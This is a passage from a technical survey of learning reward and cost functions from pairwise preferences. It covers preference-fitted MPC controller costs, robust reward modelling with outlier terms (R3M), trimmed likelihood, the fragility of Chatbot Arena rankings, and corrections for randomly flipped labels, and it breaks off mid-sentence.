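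Chen and Liu apply the fitted utility to choosing a portfolio of investments. A portfolio's payoff is linear in the amounts invested and the utility is concave, so maximising expected utility is a convex problem, as is fitting the utility. Both can therefore be solved reliably without yes-or-no variables. Chen and Liu prove that the resulting decision is robust, in a probabilistic sense, to wrong answers and to errors in the estimate, and their simulations support this. The simulations use a simulated decision-maker in place of real investors, whose answers might not follow the model.

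## Controller tuning, 2025: a fitted cost that steers a system

The amoeba study produced a reward but no reliable way to find the movement that maximises it. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) chose a form of cost that an existing type of controller can minimise while the system runs. They fitted this cost to comparisons of recorded runs, gave it to the controller and measured how the system behaved.

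### Plan, act, plan again

*Model predictive control* (MPC) steers a system using a model of how it responds. At each time step, the controller searches for the lowest-cost trajectory over the next N steps that stays within the system's limits. It carries out only the first action, then plans again at the next step from the system's new state.

The usual cost is quadratic. Let xₖ describe the system's state at step k, such as its positions and velocities, and let uₖ be the forces applied. The cost of a trajectory is

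Σₖ (xₖᵀQxₖ + uₖᵀRuₖ), summed over k = 0, …, N − 1.

The matrix Q sets the price of being away from the target, which is zero here, and R sets the price of using force.

In a simple example, a cart is at position x on a line, and a push of u moves it by u. Each matrix is then a single number, q or r. With q = 4, r = 1 and N = 2, the lowest-cost plan from x = 1 is to push by −0.8 and then do nothing, because the cost ignores the position after the last push. The controller makes the first push, which moves the cart to 0.2. It then replans and pushes by −0.16, although the old plan was to do nothing. Each push removes a share q/(q + r) of the remaining distance, so these weights give a quick controller that removes 80%, and swapping them gives a gentle one that removes 20%.

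The effect of the weights is much harder to predict in larger systems, so engineers often tune them by trial and error. Krupa and colleagues' test system has three positions, three velocities and two forces, so Q has 21 distinct entries and R has three.

### A quadratic cost is linear in its weights

An operator looks at two recorded trajectories and says which is better. Krupa and colleagues give each trajectory its own cost and predict the operator's answer from the difference between the two costs. An ordinary classifier could predict the answer from both trajectories together, but it would not give the controller a cost to minimise. They fit the cost with the logistic loss and a small penalty on large parameters.

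Suppose the operator sees the quick and gentle controllers each move the cart from x = 1, and prefers the quick one. Over two steps, the sums are:

| Run | Squared positions | Squared forces | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1.04 | 0.6656 | 1.04q + 0.6656r |
| Gentle | 1.64 | 0.0656 | 1.64q + 0.0656r |

The margin is the gentle run's cost minus the quick run's, or 0.6q − 0.6r, so the answer implies that q is greater than r. The margin is linear in the weights even though the cost is quadratic in the positions and forces.

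The expression xᵀQx is a sum of products of two state variables, each weighted by an entry of Q. If we treat these products as features, the cost for the three-mass system is a weighted sum of 24 features, and the logistic loss is also convex in the weights.

Q and R must also be *positive semidefinite*, meaning that xᵀQx and uᵀRu are never negative. Otherwise the controller might lower the cost by moving away from the target. Averaging two positive semidefinite matrices gives another, so these matrices form a convex set, and the whole fit can be a convex program.

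Other researchers have used this formulation. Wang and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Canal and colleagues with a convex program that learns a distance matrix and ideal points together. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) uses a convex program to estimate Q and R from a controller's behaviour rather than from comparisons. It fixes the sum of R's diagonal entries because doubling both Q and R would leave the best behaviour unchanged.

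The controller's search is convex too if the system's dynamics are linear. Each future state is then a linear function of the planned forces, so the cost is convex in those forces, and upper and lower limits on them are linear constraints.

### Why use 20 random starts?

Krupa and colleagues write Q as LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix with a positive diagonal, and do the same for R. Instead of solving the convex program, they adjust the entries of L with two general-purpose local solvers, Adam and L-BFGS-B. They repeat this from 20 random starts and keep the fit that best predicts the test answers.

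This form guarantees a valid Q without a specialised solver, and the same code works if a neural network replaces the quadratic cost. On average, a fit took one to three seconds on a laptop. But the margin is no longer linear in the unknowns. In the cart example, with q = l² and r = m², it becomes 0.6l² − 0.6m². A convex solver would need only one run and could certify that its answer was the best possible.

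Here, though, the factorised form creates no bad local minima. Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2022), in *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, prove that a change of variables preserves local minima for every continuous objective exactly when it is *open*, meaning that it maps each neighbourhood of a point onto a neighbourhood of its image. Each positive definite Q has exactly one factor L with a positive diagonal, and L varies continuously with Q, so the map from L to Q is open.

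The rest of the problem is also convex in Q. The penalty on the squared entries of L equals a penalty on the sum of Q's diagonal entries, which is linear in Q. The lower bounds that Krupa and colleagues place on L's diagonal correspond to a convex set of matrices Q. Every local minimum is therefore a global one. This does not hold for every factorisation. *Improved Global Guarantees for the Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization via Rank Overparameterization* (2022) describes how a local solver that adjusts a factor instead of the matrix itself can get stuck when the factor has too few columns.

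The random starts probably help for other reasons. The solvers may stop before they converge, and many weights fit a small set of comparisons almost equally well, so different starts can lead to different costs. Choosing among these costs requires more comparisons. The first test used its test set of 500 comparisons to choose, so a fit "from 20 comparisons" relied on 520. Choosing this way also makes the reported test accuracy somewhat too high.

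### A preference the cost can match

The test system is a simulated row of three objects joined by springs, with forces acting on the outer two. The controller must bring all three to rest at the target. In the first test, a hidden quadratic cost determines every pairwise preference, so some choice of Q and R fits the preferences perfectly.

Krupa and colleagues ran controllers with random weights from random starting states, recorded 50 trajectories, and drew pairs of trajectories from this set. They then ran each fitted controller for 30 steps from each of 200 new starting states and scored it by the hidden cost. Scores are scaled so that a controller using the hidden weights averages 1.

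| Comparisons | Accuracy on test pairs | Average cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 1.833 | 10.532 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.355 | 5.491 |
| 60 | 94.8% | 1.108 | 4.598 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.230 | 5.192 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.043 | 4.536 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.013 | 4.404 |
| Hidden weights known | – | 1.000 | 4.426 |

Learning from 20 comparisons removed more than half of the excess cost of random weights, and learning from 1,000 removed nearly all of it. The worst run after 1,000 comparisons had a slightly lower cost than the worst run with the hidden weights. This is possible because the controller plans 10 steps ahead, while the score covers 30 steps.

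The accuracy figures are less reliable than the costs, which come from new runs. Fifty trajectories form only 1,225 distinct pairs. If the 1,000 training pairs and 500 test pairs all come from these trajectories, as the description suggests, and neither set contains repeats, at least 275 test pairs also appear in the training set.

The fitted matrices often differed considerably from the hidden ones. The hidden Q and R have zeros off the diagonal, but the fitted ones typically had large numbers there. As with the apples, the individual weights are a poor guide to what the operator cares about, even when the resulting behaviour is good.

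### A preference the cost cannot match

In the second test, the hidden preference favors trajectories that settle faster. A trajectory's settling time is the number of steps until the objects' combined distance from the target falls to 0.1 or less and stays there. If two trajectories settle equally fast, the preference favors the one with the smaller peak force. Krupa and colleagues also removed the limits on force so the controller could settle faster.

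No quadratic cost matches this preference exactly, because settling time jumps at the threshold and a quadratic cost changes smoothly. Suppose one run has distances of 0.3, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.09, and another has 0.3, 0.11, 0 and 0. The first settles one step sooner, but the second has a lower cost on squared distance.

| Comparisons | Accuracy on test pairs | Median settling time | Longest settling time | Average peak force |
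|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 83.2% | 10 | 21 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 90.6% | 16 | over 30 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 93.6% | 9 | 14 | 3.21 |
| 400 | 94.8% | 9 | 17 | 2.38 |
| 1,000 | 94.2% | 8 | 11 | 2.38 |

With 20 comparisons, the fit predicted answers better than random weights did, but the controller took 60% longer to settle, and at least one run had not settled when the simulation ended. Even after 1,000 comparisons, the median settling time was 8 steps, compared with 6 in the recorded trajectories, although those came from different controllers and starting states.

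The rule for ties explains part of this. Settling times are small whole numbers, so ties are common, and each tie shifts the fitted cost towards favouring gentle forces. When Krupa and colleagues dropped the rule and removed tied pairs, the median after 1,000 comparisons fell to 5 steps, but the average peak force rose to 6.38, about 12 times as much as with random weights. A real operator might well object to that much force, but this version of the preference doesn't penalise it.

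### How an accurate cost can steer badly

Random weights rank about 83% of pairs correctly in both tests, probably because many of the pairs are easy. The two trajectories usually start from different states, and one that starts close to the target ranks higher under almost any weights. The controller has a harder task because it always chooses between possible trajectories that start from the same state.

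In the cart example, a fit can rank most pairs correctly and still produce a slow controller. Suppose the operator's hidden weights are q = 4 and r = 1, and the fit has them backwards. Half of the recorded runs come from the quick controller and half from the gentle one, with starting distances spread evenly between 0 and 1. The backward weights still rank about 89% of random pairs correctly, because the starting distance usually decides the answer. But they always misrank a quick and a gentle run that start from the same place. These weights produce the gentle controller, which takes 11 steps to remove 90% of the starting distance, compared with two for the quick one.

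El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, compare only trajectories that start from the same state, because comparisons across different starting states do not show how good a trajectory is relative to the alternatives from its own state. They also choose the pairs more carefully. One of their methods favours pairs for which the current cost predicts the preference with little confidence. Two nearly identical trajectories always meet that condition, so the method also favours pairs whose trajectories differ from each other and from earlier pairs.

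With 40 comparisons, 20 of them chosen this way, the controller did about as well as one fitted to 300. Judged by the hidden preference, again for fast settling, it was the better of the two from 101 of 200 starting states. However, in each round El Hasnaouy and colleagues fitted the cost twice and kept the version with the better worst-case settling time in ten trial runs. They acknowledge that a real operator would have to answer extra questions to make this choice, which would bring the total above 40.

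Even with a common starting state, test pairs cover only recorded behaviour. The controller searches all the trajectories the system can follow, and may find one to which the cost wrongly assigns a low value. Neural reward models have a similar problem. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy on pairs and the performance of the language model trained with it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that accuracy may mislead when the test pairs differ substantially from the language model's outputs during training.

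### Simulated operators and real ones

In both the 2025 and 2026 studies, a formula judged the trajectories in place of a person, so the answers were never wrong or inconsistent, even when two trajectories were almost equally good. People are less reliable, and neither study tested how many wrong answers the controller could withstand.

Other controller studies have used real judges, though only a few. In *Preference-based MPC calibration* (2020), Zhu, Bemporad and Piga tuned simulated controllers for a chemical reactor and a self-driving car, with Zhu as the judge and at most 50 runs for each. They fit a score to the controller's settings instead of its trajectories, using a convex program with slack variables for inconsistent answers. The judge sees what each setting does in practice, including the effects of replanning. The drawback is that finding the best settings requires a non-convex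 search, because the score is a sum of bumps like the kernel ratings described earlier.

Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, had three members of their laboratory tune a real quadcopter's backflip. Each started with the same settings and ran 15 trials. One ended with a small flip, one with a round flip and one with a fast flip, so a single hidden cost could not have described all three people's preferences.

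Each of them also crashed the quadcopter two or three times. The method treats a crash as a loss to every successful trial, so one crash produces many comparisons and steers later trials away from similar settings. In simulated benchmarks, this reduced crashes by up to 63%.

### When a weighted sum is the wrong model

In the second controller test, the fit contradicted about 5% of its training answers with both 400 and 1,000 comparisons, although all the answers were correct. This is a warning sign of a badly chosen cost, and more data could not remove the error. The sign would be harder to recognise with real people, because their mistakes also produce answers that no cost can fit.

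Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study how much harm such a mismatch can do. In their data, an evaluator rates an item on several criteria and then gives it an overall score, rather than comparing it with another item. They assume only that a higher rating on a criterion never lowers the overall score.

A weighted sum is much more restrictive. If it ranks an item rated (1, 2) above one rated (2, 1), it must also rank (2, 3) above (3, 2), because both margins equal the second weight minus the first. An evaluator who cares most about the second criterion until it reaches an acceptable level could disagree. Kitch and Shah prove that for some preferences, every weighted sum misranks at least a fixed share of all pairs, even if one first rescales each criterion. This worst-case result gives little indication of how often real preferences are like this.

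The weights can also mislead about what matters. Suppose a guest gives a hotel 1 if it is both clean and quiet and 0 otherwise, so the two criteria matter equally. The data contain one hotel that is both, one that is only clean and three that are only quiet. A least-squares fit without a constant term gives cleanliness a weight of 3/7 and quiet a weight of 1/7. Cleanliness appears three times as important only because the data contain more hotels that are quiet but dirty than hotels that are clean but noisy.

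To address this, they allow any function that never falls as a criterion rises, and penalize departures from a weighted sum. They choose the penalty's strength by testing on held-out data. For a fixed penalty strength, the fit is a convex program because the unknowns are the function's values and the constraints on them are linear. In simulations where an item was only as good as its worst weighted criterion, a weighted sum had 1.2 times the error of this method with 50 scores and over 13 times with 1,000. When a weighted sum was the right model, the two did about equally well.

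On Tripadvisor hotel reviews from 2019, the method reduced the error in predicting overall ratings by only about 12%. Most of the original error came from differences between reviewers that no single function of the criteria could explain. The method eliminated 69% of the error that a better function could remove. A prediction test on noisy answers can therefore make a poor model look almost as good as a better one.

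Kitch and Shah studied 75,859 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They found that one more point on a criterion added about 0.4 to a weak paper's overall rating and 1.2 to a strong paper's. A weighted sum adds the same amount to both, and it had the worst held-out error of the versions they tried.

A more flexible cost function is harder to use in a controller, which must minimise it reliably at every step. Krupa and colleagues suggest, but did not test, an input-convex neural network, which can represent more preferences than a quadratic cost while remaining convex in the trajectory. With linear dynamics, planning would still be a convex problem, though fitting the network generally would not.

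## A few badly wrong labels, 2024: reward learning with outlier terms

Bertsimas and O'Hair's program needs a yes-or-no variable for each answer it might reverse, which is impractical for language-model data, where one popular set of dialogue comparisons has more than 170,000 entries. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) proposed R3M (Robust Reward Modeling for RLHF), which needs less computation. R3M gives every comparison a continuous error term and penalises large ones. It targets badly wrong answers, such as those from an untrained annotator who prefers a household robot that works fast but damages property, or from someone who deliberately mislabels hate speech.

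### An error term for every answer

Let mᵢ be the margin of answer i. The Bradley–Terry model gives the answer a probability of σ(mᵢ). R3M changes this to σ(mᵢ + δᵢ), where δᵢ is the error term. A large δᵢ makes the answer probable even if the reward contradicts it, so the reward no longer has to explain it. The error terms could explain every answer this way, so the objective charges λ for each unit:

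minimise (1/n) Σᵢ [log(1 + exp(−(mᵢ + δᵢ))) + λ|δᵢ|] over the reward and all the δᵢ.

Penalizing the absolute values of the unknowns tends to set many of them to exactly zero, whereas penalizing their squares would leave most of them small but nonzero. The absolute-value penalty is a convex substitute for counting the nonzero terms.

If the reward is linear, mᵢ + δᵢ is linear in the weights and the error terms together, so the whole problem is convex. *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters* (Tibshirani, 2013) had already used the same method for ordinary classification. It is equivalent to adding one feature per example, equal to 1 for that example and 0 for all others, so it requires only small changes to standard software. If the reward is a neural network, the problem is still convex in the error terms when the network is fixed, but not in the network's parameters.

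The best error term for a given margin has a simple formula. A negative δᵢ would increase both parts of the objective, so δᵢ is never below zero. If it is positive, the derivative with respect to δᵢ must be zero, which gives σ(−(mᵢ + δᵢ)) = λ. Solving for δᵢ gives

δᵢ = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − mᵢ).

During training, the computer calculates δᵢ from the current margin, adjusts the network with δᵢ held fixed, and repeats these two steps. This adds almost no computation to training.

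### A cap on the slope

Putting the formula back into the objective shows what the method does. Let t = log(1/λ − 1). If the margin m is at least t, the error term is zero and the loss is the ordinary logistic loss. If m is below t, then m + δ always equals t, and only the penalty λ(t − m) still depends on the margin:

loss = log(1 + exp(−m)) if m ≥ t,

loss = −log(1 − λ) + λ(t − m) if m < t.

The second line has a slope of −λ, the same as the logistic loss at t, so the two parts join smoothly. R3M is therefore the logistic loss with the size of its slope capped at λ, and one could implement it without any error terms.

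The size of the slope measures how hard an answer pulls on the fit:

| Margin | Error term, λ = 0.2 | Pull, logistic loss | Pull, λ = 0.2 | Pull, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 6.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| −1 | 2.39 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With λ = 0.2, a flipped label at margin −5 pulls with strength 0.2 instead of 0.99, but a borderline answer's pull also drops, from 0.5 to 0.2. An answer gets an error term whenever the fitted reward gives it less than a 1 − λ chance, here 80%, so even some answers that agree with the fit are treated as partly wrong. The loss then resembles a hinge loss, with a straight slope followed by a nearly flat stretch. If λ is close to 1, only badly wrong answers get error terms, but they keep most of their pull.

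A similar result holds for squared errors. In *Robust Statistical Ranking*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014) fit scores to comparisons that record how strongly a person prefers one item. They add a penalised outlier term for each comparison and show that this is equivalent to using *Huber's loss*, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Huber's loss limits each outlier's influence on the scores, which matters more here because squared error sets no limit. They also prove that the method can identify the outliers in randomly chosen comparisons, provided the outliers are strong enough.

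### Honest disagreement looks like error

Along with the real mistakes, the cap weakens honest minority answers, which help to show how close two options are.

Suppose 100 people each compare two options that differ by one unit of a single feature, and 88 prefer the option with more of it. The ordinary fit gives a weight of log(88/12) = 1.99. Now add two badly wrong answers that prefer less of the feature, about options five units apart:

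| Cap λ | Weight without the wrong answers | Weight with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary fit) | 1.99 | 1.27 |
| 0.8 | 2.10 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 2.61 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 3.57 | 2.94 |

The two wrong answers lower the ordinary estimate of the weight by more than a third. With λ = 0.5 the estimate is nearly right, but only because the cap raises it by about as much as the wrong answers lower it. Without wrong answers, the same cap makes the estimate too high.

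More data does not remove this bias. When λ is below 0.5, the capped fit's estimate of a true reward difference d approaches log(exp(d)/λ − 1) as the number of answers grows. With λ = 0.2, a true difference of 2 becomes 3.58, a difference of 1 becomes 2.53, and a difference of 0.1 becomes 1.51. The better option in each pair still has the higher reward, but a slight preference looks strong.

The cap also fails to control the influence of answers about options that are very far apart. An answer's influence on a weight is its slope times the difference in the feature. In the earlier example of ten correct answers and one mistake about options 20 units apart, an ordinary logistic fit gives a weight of −0.05, which has the wrong sign. With λ = 0.2 the weight is even worse, at −0.11, because the cap also weakens the ten correct answers. The remedy is again to scale the differences to length one.

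In Tibshirani's simulations, error terms helped more when the mislabelled examples were clear cases than when they were chosen at random. In one simulation, the examples had 50 features and 30% of the negative labels were flipped at random. Accuracy was 79.6% for ordinary logistic regression, 81.1% with error terms, and 87.1% for a model that estimates how often labels flip. In another, the examples had one feature and the mislabelled ones were those that should have been most clearly negative. Error terms raised accuracy from 87.1% to 91.7%, slightly above the 91.2% of the model that estimates flips.

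### What the error bound proves

Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound for a simplified setting in which each of K prompt–response pairs has its own reward. If s of the n answers have a nonzero true error term, then with high probability

E + (1/n) Σᵢ (δ̂ᵢ − δᵢ*)² ≤ (4/γ²) × (4s/n + C₀K/n).

E is the average squared error in the reward differences, δ̂ᵢ and δᵢ* are the estimated and true error terms, C₀ is a constant, and γ depends on how large the rewards and error terms can be. The part with K/n matches the rate that Zhu and colleagues proved for clean data. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that if s is no larger than K, the reward learned from corrupted answers can be as accurate as one learned from clean answers.

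However, the theorem sets the penalty so high that the method has no effect. The objective averages the loss over the n comparisons, then adds a penalty of 1/n per unit of error term. Increasing an error term by one unit adds 1/n to the penalty but reduces the average loss by less than 1/n, because the slope of the logistic loss is always below 1. Every estimated error term is therefore zero, and the estimator is ordinary maximum likelihood. In the notation used above, this penalty is λ = 1, a cap that the slope never reaches. The version published at the NeurIPS conference still uses this value.

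The bound therefore shows that ordinary maximum likelihood tolerates a small number of wrong answers, but it does not show any advantage for R3M. At this penalty, R3M cannot identify any outliers. The proof requires a penalty at least as large as the pull of any answer, so it does not cover the smaller penalties used in the experiments.

The constant 4/γ² is also very large. It is about 1.5 million if the squared rewards sum to at most 1 and the error terms can be as large as 5, which is enough to make a wrong answer at least 97% likely. With rewards this small, E cannot exceed 8 even without the bound, so the bound is informative only if fewer than about one answer in 750,000 is wrong.

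### Simulated robots

The case for R3M therefore rests on its experiments. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots, called HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper, with neural rewards fitted to comparisons of their movements. A known reward generated the answers, with three types of noise:

- *Stochastic*: the chance of preferring the better option is σ(difference/τ), so a higher τ makes the answers more random.
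- *Myopic*: the simulated judge gives more weight to the end of each clip than to its beginning.
- *Irrational*: the judge gets the clearest comparisons wrong. In batches of 64, the three noise levels flip the 4, 8 or 16 pairs with the largest true differences.

They ran every setting with ten random seeds. A score of 1 means that the robot did as well as one trained on the true reward. The scores below are for the highest noise level of each type, with standard deviations:

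| Noise | Robot | Logistic loss | R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | HalfCheetah | 0.79 ± 0.31 | 0.89 ± 0.12 |
| | Ant | 0.53 ± 0.27 | 0.66 ± 0.23 |
| | Hopper | 0.36 ± 0.02 | 0.65 ± 0.20 |
| Myopic | HalfCheetah | 0.69 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.11 |
| | Ant | 0.77 ± 0.14 | 0.82 ± 0.08 |
| | Hopper | 0.52 ± 0.38 | 0.54 ± 0.35 |
| Irrational | HalfCheetah | 0.09 ± 0.25 | 0.21 ± 0.29 |
| | Ant | 0.21 ± 0.12 | 0.26 ± 0.11 |
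| | Hopper | 0.08 ± 0.15 | 0.16 ± 0.13 |

Across all noise levels, R3M had the higher average in 26 of 27 settings. Many of the differences are small compared with the spread between seeds, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be pure luck.

Some of R3M's advantage over the logistic loss may come from tuning. Bukharin and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest true return, which a designer without the true reward could not do. They also tried nine values of λ for R3M in addition to the settings they varied for both methods, so they picked its best result from nine times as many combinations. In the case they examined, however, values of λ close to the chosen one also beat the logistic loss.

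The results do not fit the idea of a few outliers very well. Irrational noise comes closest to it, but both methods did very badly with a quarter of the answers flipped. Some of the largest gains came with stochastic noise, which contains no outliers in the model's sense. This noise divides every reward difference by τ, which is the same as dividing every reward by τ, so the answers still follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly and the best behaviour does not change. The cap may have helped there by making the network less likely to fit random answers.

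The chosen values of λ support the same conclusion. In 20 of the 27 settings λ was 0.5 or lower, so every answer that contradicted the fit had a nonzero error term. In seven of these λ was 0.1, and even an answer to which the fitted model gives an 85% probability then has one. At these values R3M is better described as a different loss function for all the data than as a detector of rare mistakes.

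### Dialogues and summaries

Bukharin and colleagues also added the error terms to DPO and trained Llama-2 7B, a language model from 2023, on human comparisons of dialogues and of summaries of Reddit posts. They first left the labels unchanged to test whether these popular data sets already contained enough labeling errors to matter. Another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, compared each trained model's responses to 800 prompts with those of the model before preference training.

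The preprint and the published paper give different win rates. The published figures have confidence intervals over three seeds:

| Method | Dialogue, preprint | Dialogue, published | Summaries, preprint | Summaries, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.2 ± 3.9% | 57.7% | 60.0 ± 1.0% |
| R3M with DPO | 64.1% | 63.5 ± 3.2% | 62.1% | 62.3 ± 0.2% |
| SLiC | 62.3% | 62.6 ± 1.5% | 58.4% | 59.5 ± 0.5% |
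| Data filtering | 55.1% | 53.3 ± 0.7% | 62.6% | 63.2 ± 0.7% |

Data filtering trains a DPO model, discards the comparisons that this model fits poorly, and trains again, which doubles the training compute. Filtering did slightly better than R3M on summaries but was the worst of these four methods on dialogue.

R3M beat DPO on both tasks, though their intervals overlap on dialogue. SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, was less than one point behind R3M on dialogue, so the paper's claim that R3M is significantly better than every other method except filtering on summaries is too strong for that task. When the researchers flipped 10% or 20% of the labels at random, R3M still beat DPO, and its lead on summaries grew.

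R3M gave nonzero error terms to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the summary data may be noisier. Claude agreed with the human label less often on comparisons with nonzero error terms, so those labels probably include more mistakes, or at least more disputable ones.

These percentages are not error rates, because R3M flags an answer only when the model gives it a low enough chance. For dialogue, the researchers tried values of λ from 0.75 to 0.85, which put the cutoff between 25% and 15%. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) puts the noise in the same dialogue data at about 25–30%, which suggests that R3M leaves most wrong answers unflagged.

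The error terms also seem unlikely to have raised the dialogue win rate by six points, because they changed training so little. At these values of λ, the cap reduces a flagged answer's influence on training by at most a quarter, and only 1.2% of answers were flagged. None would have been flagged at the start, because DPO begins with every margin at zero. Differences between runs and the extra tuning of λ may explain much of the gain.

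More recent methods also reduce the influence of suspicious data, but they use different criteria to select it. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) introduces GAPO, which gives less weight to comparisons whose margins are fragile. GAPO does not model label errors, but it beat methods designed for noisy labels at every error rate tested. When the chance of a flip depended on response length and at least 20% of labels were wrong, one of those methods did worse than plain DPO, while GAPO's performance declined gradually.

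*PORT* (2026) adjusts the weight of individual tokens, the word fragments that make up a response, because a bad comparison may still contain useful parts. Its win rate was about 4% better than the best competitor's under two types of noise. On another measure, its lead over the best method that weights whole responses grew from 0.03 to 0.06 as the noise level rose from 20% to 40%.

### Discarding the worst-fitting answers

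An answer with capped influence still affects the fit, however implausible it is. *Trimmed maximum likelihood* removes implausible answers from the fit. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) assume that an attacker has changed up to a fraction ε of the n comparisons. They look for the weights and the subset of (1 − ε)n answers that together give the highest likelihood.

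In the example with 88 answers against 12 and two badly wrong ones, discarding the two worst-fitting answers gives 1.99, the same estimate as without the mistakes. But trimming depends on a good guess of ε. If the estimator discards ten answers, eight of them come from the 12 honest minority answers, and the estimated weight rises to log(88/4) = 3.09.

Choosing the best subset is not a convex problem and is hard in general. Mandal and colleagues instead alternate between two easier steps, keeping the answers that the current weights fit best and refitting the weights to those answers. They stop when the likelihood barely improves. For a linear reward, each refit is a convex problem, but the whole procedure may stop at a poor solution.

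In the example with ten correct answers and one mistake about options 20 units apart, an ordinary fit gives a slightly negative weight. Under that weight, the mistake has a probability of about 74% and each correct answer has about 49%, so the mistake looks like the most reliable answer. The estimator then discards a correct answer, and the next fit gives an even more negative weight. Statisticians call it *swamping* when bad data make good data look like outliers. Mandal and colleagues' method reduces this danger by first rescaling the feature differences and filtering out unusual ones.

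This bound applies to an estimator that removes answers, unlike the bound for R3M. If there are enough clean comparisons and they vary enough in every direction of the feature space, the error in the weights shrinks almost in proportion to ε, the share of bad answers. Under weaker conditions on the data, the loss in performance of the final behaviour shrinks only as the square root or fourth root of ε. The fourth root is a weak guarantee, because reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% would cut the bound by only about two thirds.

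These results assume linear rewards, and Mandal and colleagues have tested the method only in preliminary grid-world simulations, leaving language models to future work. Nika, Mandal and colleagues extend the approach to several agents, each with its own preference label, in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### How two votes can change a ranking

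Even without knowing which answers are wrong, we can check how much a result depends on a few of them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this for Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two language models and a Bradley–Terry fit to their votes ranks the models. Removing two of the 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, changed which model came first.

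Trying every subset of votes would take far too long, so the method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes with the largest estimated effects, and fits the ranking again. The second fit confirms any reported change, but the method may miss smaller subsets that would also have produced it.

GPT-4-0125-preview ranked first, but removing the two votes put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a loss to a much weaker opponent has a pull close to 1, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, classified both votes as atypical of what users would prefer.

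A cap of 0.5 would have made these two defeats count no more than defeats by an equally rated model. But GPT-4-1106-preview had been in more comparisons than any other model, so two votes could only have mattered if the top two scores were almost the same. No robust loss function can separate two models that the data barely distinguish. The two votes were also chosen for their effect on the ranking, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader.

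Other rankings were less fragile, but most still depended on a small share of the data:

| Data | Judge | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Match results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
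| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues think MT-bench is more stable because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also compares only six models, and a wide gap between the top two would also make it more stable. Huang and colleagues recommend asking people how confident they are, filtering out uninformative prompts and improving the quality of the votes.

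When the Bradley–Terry model combines strong preferences, a small change in one can also cause a large change in its prediction. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example in which people prefer A to C 99% of the time and C to B 2% of the time. The model then predicts that 67% will prefer A to B. If the first figure falls to 98%, the prediction falls to 50%. With 100 answers about A and C, changing one answer from A to C would therefore turn the predicted preference for A over B into a tie.

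## Randomly flipped labels, 2025: corrected losses and the limits of convexity

R3M and trimming identify individual answers that fit badly. This approach fails when mistakes occur at the same rate everywhere, because a reversed answer about two similar options looks just like an honest minority answer. But an estimator given the overall share of mistakes can correct for them without identifying which answers are wrong.

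In the *flip model*, every recorded answer has the same probability ε, below one half, of being the reverse of the true one. If a share p of true answers favours an option, the expected recorded share is

q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to ε = 5% because a random answer is wrong half the time.

In the earlier example with 5% of answers reversed, the fitted differences were too small. With ε = 20% the bias is larger, and a plain Bradley–Terry fit turns true differences of 2 and 1 into 0.99 and 0.57. If a leads b by 1 and b leads c by 1, the recorded answers imply leads of 0.57 each, but a lead of 0.99 for a over c instead of their sum, 1.14. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward can match every preference exactly only if the implied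 differences sum to zero around each triangle of options. No reward can therefore match these three leads, even though the true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The mismatch reveals the flip rate in principle, but a gap of 0.15 would exceed twice its standard error only after about 2,400 answers on each of the three pairs. Real preferences can also break the triangle rule without any flips.

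### A loss that is right on average

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that ε is known and build it into the loss. Let ℓ(m) be the logistic loss at margin m. Their corrected loss is

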